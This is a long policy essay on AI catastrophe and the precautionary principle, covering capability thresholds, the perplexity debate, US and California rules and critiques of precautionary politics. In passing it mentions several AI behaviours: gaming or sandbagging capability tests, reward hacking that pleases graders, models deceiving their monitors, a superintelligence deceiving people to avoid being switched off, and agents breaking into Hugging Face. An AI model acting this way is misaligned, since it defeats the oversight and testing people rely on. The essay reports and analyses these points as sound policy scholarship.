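The wording of Trump's executive order is almost the opposite of precautionary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published two days after the order, argued that it ruled out an AI equivalent of the drug regulator but created what such a regulator would most need, a government measure of when a model becomes dangerous.

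Within weeks the administration had gone further than the order. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, officials used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public use. On 26 June, FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, reported that OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Its writer had predicted that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the scheme's framework in August but had not published it. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models the framework covered.

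This is the closest American AI policy has come to the kind of governing that Aradau and van Munster described. Officials combined an exceptional measure, the export ban, with a routine one, classified testing, against a danger they did not explain in public. But outsiders can't tell whether this was precautionary, because officials may have acted on suspicion or on secret test results showing exactly what Fable could break into. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so even Anthropic may not have seen everything.

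They were worried about hacking, which can be very serious but is usually repairable. The measure was also temporary, and by November Anthropic was offering the public a newer version of Fable. The episode therefore has perhaps one of the four features, the shifted burden of proof. It came from export law rather than any rule about AI catastrophe, so a search for precaution limited to AI statutes would have missed it.

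### What to measure

Computing power is the easiest thing to set a threshold on, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and inspectors can count chips. A company training for 100 days on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 120 chips to reach the treaty's limit, 1,200 to reach the European one and 12,000 to reach California's. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed limit become more capable every year. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions annually from January 2027.

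Altman and Brockman want the limits to apply to the gap between AI and people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. No AI company has come closer to a zero-risk commitment, though this one covers only that outcome. In the same essay, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

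Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. If a model gave the first of two words in a passage a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and does not require a scenario about weapons or hackers.

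Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a perplexity limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious. Companies usually train a model to predict text first and then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach it to carry out tasks. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could go on improving its model in the second stage. *AI 2027* expected systems to learn at that stage to please their graders instead of doing honest work, so the limit might steer companies towards the kind of training that worries people most.

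The measure also looks easy to game. A company would want its model to seem less capable, and would only have to make it predict badly on the chosen passages. Inspectors could choose the passages in secret and run the test themselves, but that would need the kind of outside body that neither company can create alone.

The two sides in this exchange argued about which number to use to tell whether a model had become more powerful, a question people can settle by experiment. Neither side argued about the probability of extinction.

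### Preparing instead of forbidding

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI now while they build the ability to regulate it well later. They reject both precaution and leaving AI to the market, but they usefully distinguish two kinds of precautionary principle. The hard version forbids anything that might endanger the public until its promoter proves it safe, and they think it ignores the harm that regulation can do. The version in European law, which the code of practice for the AI Act invokes, weighs the costs of acting against the costs of not acting. Winter and Bullock allow that this milder version may be compatible with their own view.

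They concede that the argument from infinite loss is "theoretically sound" but say that it gives little guidance about AI. Their first reason is that democracies that restrict AI would leave its development to authoritarian states. This counts against one country stopping alone, but much less against a treaty that included China, which they dismiss as politically unrealistic. They also point out that the benefits might be infinite too, because a capable AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is again the problem of infinity on both sides of the inequality, and here it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that mentioning extinction settles the question.

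They would replace precaution with the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept coal plants running, and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law about home taping that personal computers soon made pointless. These are fair examples, but we can only have a record of technologies that humanity survived, so the rule is least useful for judging extinction risk.

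Winter and Bullock use "radical" to mean that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They say that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some good effect would justify its cost a thousand times over. That is true only if the good effect is worth at least 20,000 times what the measure costs. The same arithmetic makes extinction outweigh every other consideration, but Winter and Bullock apply it to public spending and not to lost innovation, which is the loss they care about. Bullock (2026) later contrasted optionality with precaution, which he described as restricting frontier models until developers can prove them safe. But a government that spends heavily to prepare for a danger before it has proof is being precautionary in the Rio Declaration's mild sense.

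Winter and Bullock list modest measures: reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, information-sharing between allied governments, definitions that officials can update quickly, testing before release, and better security for the models. California already does some of this. Winter and Bullock also warned in April 2026 that an unprepared government might one day regulate clumsily and excessively, and the withdrawal of Fable in June gave the warning some support.

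They have difficulty knowing when to use the ability they have built. They say that a government should act once regulation is clearly necessary. For a danger that might arrive suddenly, that moment could come very late, and companies with a great deal of money at stake would dispute that it had come at all. Even a poor threshold agreed in advance deals with this better, because people argue about when to act before anybody has a product to protect.

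Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, proposed another alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will improve quickly, but expect its effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover, for example through backup systems and hospitals that can work offline.

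Aradau and van Munster would class this with preparedness, and it would suit the slow catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes. It would have helped in July, when a single exposed credential let agents into Hugging Face. It can't help after extinction, but Kapoor and his co-authors can still recommend it consistently because they don't assume that automated AI research ends in superintelligence. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what is likely to happen. If they changed their minds, they would presumably want different measures, so their choice of measures also depends on an estimate of likelihood.

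### Half of the calculation

Thresholds, tests and disclosure fit poorly into either of Aradau and van Munster's categories, insurance and precaution. Insurance relies on the rate of past accidents, and nobody has such a rate for AI catastrophes. Precaution in their sense does not rely on evidence, whereas a company that runs these tests continually produces it.

Toxicologists distinguish a substance's hazard, which is its capacity to cause harm, from its risk, which is the chance that it will. A bottle of acid is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and on a kitchen table, but the risk is higher on the table. Tests of AI capability measure hazard. They can show that a model is able to break into a server or explain how to make a toxin, but not how often somebody will ask it to, or whether it would do so unprompted. Terrorism modellers have much the same problem, because they can estimate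 the damage a bomb would do more easily than the chance that someone will use one.

Regulation by capability therefore uses half of the insurer's calculation and leaves out the half that nobody can do. It counts as calculation if the test is whether a different result would have changed the decision. A higher score brings stronger safeguards under Anthropic's policy and can make a model a covered one under the executive order. Precaution enters when the result is doubtful, because somebody then has to decide whether to treat an unclear score as a pass or a fail, and how large a margin to leave. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 was precautionary in this limited way, and so is the safety margin in the European code.

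The 2007 account did not cover direct tests of capability because its suspects were people. Police could not measure a person's capacity for terrorism, so they looked for signs and inferred intentions from them. A developer can measure what its AI model is able to do and repeat the test many times. But it must still rely on signs to judge what the model would do with those abilities, and evidence from staged tests is weakest on that question.

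Disclosure may eventually supply some of the missing data on how often AI fails. Accident insurance became possible once people counted injuries in factories, and SB 53 requires companies to start reporting a narrow class of AI failures. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. If companies report honestly, a few years of summaries might give a rate for smaller failures, such as models deceiving the people who monitor them. The summaries won't give a rate for extinction, but a steep rise in smaller failures would be a good reason to revise any estimate of it.

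## What the critique says precaution does to politics, and whether it holds for AI

Aradau and van Munster object to precaution mainly because of what it does to politics. The strength of their objection depends largely on who bears the burden when officials act on doubt. At Belmarsh it fell on prisoners who could not see the evidence against them, whereas California's reporting rules apply to companies with revenues above $500 million.

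The critique makes four charges against precaution, though the end of the 2007 article doesn't clearly separate them. The first is that when officials decide at the limit of what anyone knows, their decisions become arbitrary and replace those of judges. The second is that urgency crowds out debate, the third is that suspicion no longer needs evidence, and the fourth is that pointing to facts is no longer an effective form of criticism. Each charge could be true without the others, and some fit AI policy much better than others.

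### Officials in place of judges

A criminal court weighs evidence of what a person did, but a precautionary government wants to act before anybody has done anything. Aradau and van Munster argue that courts cannot handle this kind of responsibility, so administrators decide instead, by the rule of zero risk.

They use "arbitrary" too broadly to support their conclusion. An official who acts on thin evidence isn't acting arbitrarily if he follows a published rule that applies to everybody and the person affected can appeal. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary in the sense that 31 would have done as well, but most people don't consider a speeding fine persecution. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is arbitrary in the same harmless way. The state's attorney general also has to go to court to collect a penalty under SB 53. The European Commission can fine an AI company without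 going to court, but the company can ask the European Union's judges to cancel the fine.

The charge fits American federal policy better. Under Trump's order, one intelligence chief decides which models are covered, using secret evidence. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos out of public use in June 2026 were also hard to challenge, because American law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic could afford lawyers and was selling a newer model within months, so its burden was light compared with a prisoner's. The controls also burdened customers who had built their work around the models and had no say in the decision.

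Aradau and van Munster did not foresee that companies would make so many of these decisions. In 2025 Anthropic itself judged whether Claude Opus 4 was safe enough to sell, and in 2026 it dropped its promise that it would stop unilaterally. Nobody outside the company could appeal either decision. Aradau and van Munster ended by asking for "forms of accountability that take precautions against a precautionary politics of arbitrary decisions". The yearly outside audit in SB 1047 would have been a modest example.

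### Whether urgency crowds out debate

Beck hoped that awareness of catastrophic risk would lead people to deliberate slowly in global public forums. Aradau and van Munster expected "a politics of speed" instead, and after 2001 they had good grounds. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

American legislators have moved much more slowly on AI. About two years and four months passed between the 2023 extinction statement and Newsom's signature on SB 53. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had died in an AI attack, but it shows that warnings of extinction do not produce emergency laws by themselves. Californians argued about SB 1047 for nearly eight months, and legislators amended it after companies complained. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six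 months, and none did.

The public has not panicked either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that communication strategies built on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the story involves them. People grow more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

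Urgency can also be a reason to start debating. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal note that the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, expected to succeed in two to five years. The public may lose its chance to shape that project if it does not do so now, so Lazar and Pascal want democracies to decide whether to allow the project at all.

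Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a further reason to argue early. They examine the claim that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it could stop a dangerous machine, the simplest being the decision not to build it, as Steven Pinker advises. They think the later checkpoints, such as refusing the machine weapons or switching it off, offer little protection because a superintelligence could persuade or deceive the people in charge of them. If they are right, emergency powers would come too late, and people who fear extinction should want a long public argument before the machine is built.

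The nuclear precedent is less reassuring. Cremer and Kemp describe how the danger of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons and to build up unprecedented military secrecy. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the general tendency of governments to use a disaster to reassert their authority and hide how they use it. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. That is suggestive, but a government may also use more powers because it can see that a disaster is worse than the statistics show.

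Demands for exceptional speed in AI have often come from people who want to build it faster. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI sooner.

### Two ways of talking about danger

Whether a speaker names an enemy seems to make a large difference here. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied American speech acts in twenty-five texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, independent experts, CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty labels, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often the labels appeared and which appeared together.

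Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two ways of speaking. In one, speakers identify an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. In the other, they describe diffuse future dangers and propose to manage them through monitoring and regulation. The clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Biden's 2023 executive order. The commission mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the tags in its report and 1.60 per cent in Biden's order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 and 20.32 per cent. Part of this contrast reflects each body's job, since a national security commission would be expected to focus on security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge this, and treat a possible difference between the Trump and Biden administrations as unproven.

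Their counts across all the texts support the distinction unevenly. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. Since "risk" was only about three times as common as "threat" overall, regulation seems to belong with talk of risk. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is close to what the overall frequencies predict. But "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" did so once. Naming an enemy therefore separates the two ways of speaking better than the word "threat" does.

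Precaution in the Rio sense resembles the language of risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a table from other scholars in which talk of risk justifies "precautionary measures, including the introduction of safety margins", and talk of threat justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. By that table, the safety margin in the European code of practice is precaution and the invasion of Iraq is not. Aradau and van Munster meant their concept of precaution to cover both. Their criticisms about speed and judges therefore apply mostly to the language of threat, whereas most AI laws use the language of risk.

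Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the 2007 article for a different drawback of talking about risk, which is that it can spread a vague, permanent insecurity through everyday life and teach people to monitor their own behaviour. They still prefer talk of risk, and would like governments eventually to handle AI through ordinary politics, as they handle medicines and aircraft. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, so they are hardly hostile to people who warn of catastrophe.

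They also show that talking about an enemy can have good results. If Washington made AI companies guard their models to stop China copying them, the same safeguards would keep the models away from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly for its own security, and an international ban followed.

### Suspicion without evidence

Aradau and van Munster write that the possibility of irreparable damage "severs suspicion from knowledge". This is mostly untrue of AI companies. Officials who suspect that a model is dangerous can have it tested, and the company usually knows more about the model than they do. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR's investigators had too many records to read.

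Ordinary users are easier to suspect without evidence. A safeguard that blocks questions about pathogens treats every biology student who asks one as a possible poisoner, though the student only loses an answer and doesn't spend three years in prison. Cremer and Kemp worry about something much worse, Bostrom's sketch of a world in which everyone wears a recording device. They cite the lack of evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organisations most able to create a catastrophe, such as powerful states, military industries and very large technology firms, often control the surveillance. A system meant to watch everybody would then miss those organisations.

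Suspicion could do the most damage between states. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider a country that thinks a rival is close to a decisive AI system and attacks the rival's data centres first. Cremer and Kemp quote an early argument by Bostrom that countries must treat even another country's decision to develop a technology that could cause extinction as aggression. An attack on those grounds would resemble the Iraq war, since the attacker would be acting on intelligence about a capability the other side might not have. The victims would be people near the data centres, and perhaps many more if the rival struck back.

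The treaty drafted by Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues is one of the most precautionary proposals, but its inspections would give governments something better than suspicion to act on. That could make such an attack less likely.

### The veto as a test of whether facts matter

Critics of the war on terror often answered worst-case scenarios with facts. The sociologist Charles Tilly, for instance, remarked that al-Qaeda is not the World Bank, meaning that small groups could not easily repeat an attack as large and costly as the one on 11 September. Aradau and van Munster thought such challenges were "increasingly powerless" against officials who no longer based their decisions on knowledge.

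The critique does not fit Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The bill's supporters warned of a catastrophe, and Newsom agreed that California could not wait for one before acting. He vetoed the bill on factual grounds, objecting that it wrongly singled out large models. The warning did not protect the bill from criticism, and the people who gave it had to supply the proof.

It is less clear that Newsom vetoed the bill because of the facts. Swoboda and colleagues report that he also worried it would burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation. Several large companies had lobbied against the bill, and a governor may stress evidence because it is the most respectable of his reasons. Later events have slightly weakened his factual case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the models of a leading developer, the kind of company SB 1047 singled out, though one incident cannot show that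 small models are safe.

British legislators were not swayed by the worst case either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out, which Cheney would have treated as a reason to act on it.

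Aradau and van Munster probably overstated precaution's effect on politics, even for terrorism. The failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq did not stop the war, but it made later wars harder to start. In August 2013 the House of Commons refused to support military action in Syria after a chemical attack, and many members mentioned Iraq.

Demands for evidence can also serve the powerful. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, describes a December 1953 meeting of American cigarette executives. They decided to ask for more research on smoking instead of directly fighting the scientific findings. This helped to hold off regulation that would have been a justified precaution. Some opposition to SB 1047 may have worked in the same way.

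When officials withdrew Fable in June 2026, critics were powerless for the simpler reason that the government had not published its evidence, so they had nothing to check.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have replaced the cigarette makers' method with talk of future catastrophe, meant to make present harms look small. He notes that Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe one. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

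He does not claim that anyone planned this, and the record is mixed. The AI Act as adopted includes duties for the most powerful general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. Musk supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Spreading fear of extinction would also be an unwise way to escape regulation, since legislators might respond with a bill. A better version of the accusation is that some companies welcome warnings of extinction as long as they stay vague.

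His colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp, make a more careful case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to reasoning that multiplies a small probability by countless future lives, so that human rights today can never outweigh the result. They write that present and long-term concerns are not incompatible, "but because one framework is designed to override the other", the two remain at odds. They also consider the business logic convenient, since profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and if it does not, nobody will be left to care about profits.

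Someone who counts only the people now alive can still take extinction seriously. But Müller and Spielkamp are right that people prefer to focus on risks with short, simple causes. Violations of rights could erode democracy, and damaged democracies might fail to cooperate against a real danger. This is a plausible route to disaster, but it is much harder to put into a formula.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The subtitle combines the complaints that AGI is an illusion and that it distracts from other problems. Either could be true without the other, since an illusion need not distract anybody and a real danger can take attention from another real danger.

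Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. Together they imply that talk of existential risk is a distraction, but Swoboda and colleagues think neither premise is well supported. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, since private funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Executives also dominate policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing dangers down. Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophe but signed several about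 deepfakes and other current problems.

They concede that some distraction is possible, because money spent cleaning biased training data may do little to prevent extinction. But they are too quick to dismiss the link between fear of AI and investment. Worry about AGI helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the fear did contribute to the race, even if ChatGPT brought in most of the money. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI extinction risk.

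The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits from AI. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the participants were American and British, and the headlines about catastrophe raised their fear of it. They remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce that worry. This is strong evidence against the idea that the public can fear only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about a legislature with limited sitting days or a foundation with a fixed budget.

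Experts also spread their concern across many AI risks, and concern about extinction has not displaced concern about the others. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each chose their top three concerns from a list of 24. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent.

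A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to it, and its title gives a fair rule for the whole dispute: the larger the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before people should investigate it. Investigating a danger is a much smaller step than banning a technology or starting a war, so a low bar for investigation does not imply a low bar for either of those.

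### Who should decide which risks to take

Cremer and Kemp are scholars of existential risk who think their own field has become dangerous. They object to what they call its techno-utopian approach, which combines the beliefs that people should become something more than human, that total wellbeing is what matters, and that the far future outweighs the present. They point out that, under Bostrom's early definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, and most of humanity would probably disagree. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

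They also want ordinary citizens to judge the field's recommendations in deliberative assemblies. They argue that the choice concerns everybody and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that would sacrifice them for a distant utopia. They expect diverse groups to judge better too, based on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. But Hong and Page assumed that everyone in the group agrees on what counts as a better answer, and people who disagree about AI often don't agree on that.

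Democratic control would not necessarily make policy less precautionary. Cremer and Kemp observe that experts often complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's own poll wanted superintelligence delayed until scientists agree that it is safe. Aradau and van Munster describe precaution as something a sovereign imposes, but much of the demand for precaution on AI seems to come from the public.

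Cremer and Kemp also prefer precaution. They fear emergency powers and surveillance, and they ask why the field so seldom considered stopping dangerous technologies. They cite the 1976 convention against military weather modification as evidence that bans can work. Many people have considered stopping AI since they wrote, as the Statement on Superintelligence shows. A ban would also need some surveillance, though perhaps only of data centres.

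### What the account cannot tell us

Aradau and van Munster wrote in 2007 that what matters for their approach is "not whether terrorism can be controlled or not, but the dispositif". This choice is defensible because officials keep secret files, and a critic who argued about the size of the danger would usually lose to someone claiming to know more. By leaving the danger aside, Aradau and van Munster could notice who was locked up, who was watched, and who no longer had to give reasons, but they never offered to say which precautions were justified.

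But their criticisms contain judgments of that kind. Anyone who calls a decision arbitrary, or says that suspicion has lost contact with knowledge, is comparing what officials did with what the evidence supported. The story of the Belmarsh prisoner who donated boots to Chechen rebels shocks readers because boots are poor evidence of terrorism. If he had donated explosives, the government could have held him by the same procedure, and far fewer readers would have objected.

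Asbestos shows how much this leaves out. Britain did not ban the last kind until 1999, about 90 years after its factory inspectors first gave warnings, and diseases caused by asbestos still kill about 5,000 people there every year. A total ban has several of the features that Aradau and van Munster found in the war on terror, including the aim of zero risk and the concern with irreversible harm. Someone using their terms would describe an early ban on asbestos much like the invasion of Iraq, though the ban would have saved many thousands of lives and the invasion cost many thousands.

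Blair therefore asked his constituents a fair question, whether they would rather he acted wrongly or waited wrongly, though his own answer was bad. Inaction is also a decision under uncertainty, and its harms fall on other people. The delay over asbestos harmed workers. If Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, the harm will fall on the public, whom nobody asked to accept the risk.

Aradau and van Munster could have applied their method to inaction, and AI would be a good place to start. Those who want to race also act on an imagined future, in which China reaches superintelligence first and the loss can never be reversed. They can't prove this will happen, and they ask for urgency and exceptional spending to prevent it. Their argument has the same precautionary form as the case for a treaty to stop. A legislator choosing between the two could learn from Aradau and van Munster to ask who would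 suffer from a mistake and who could appeal against it. But to find out which mistake is more likely, the legislator would need METR's records, the companies' tests and the arguments about what such machines would do.
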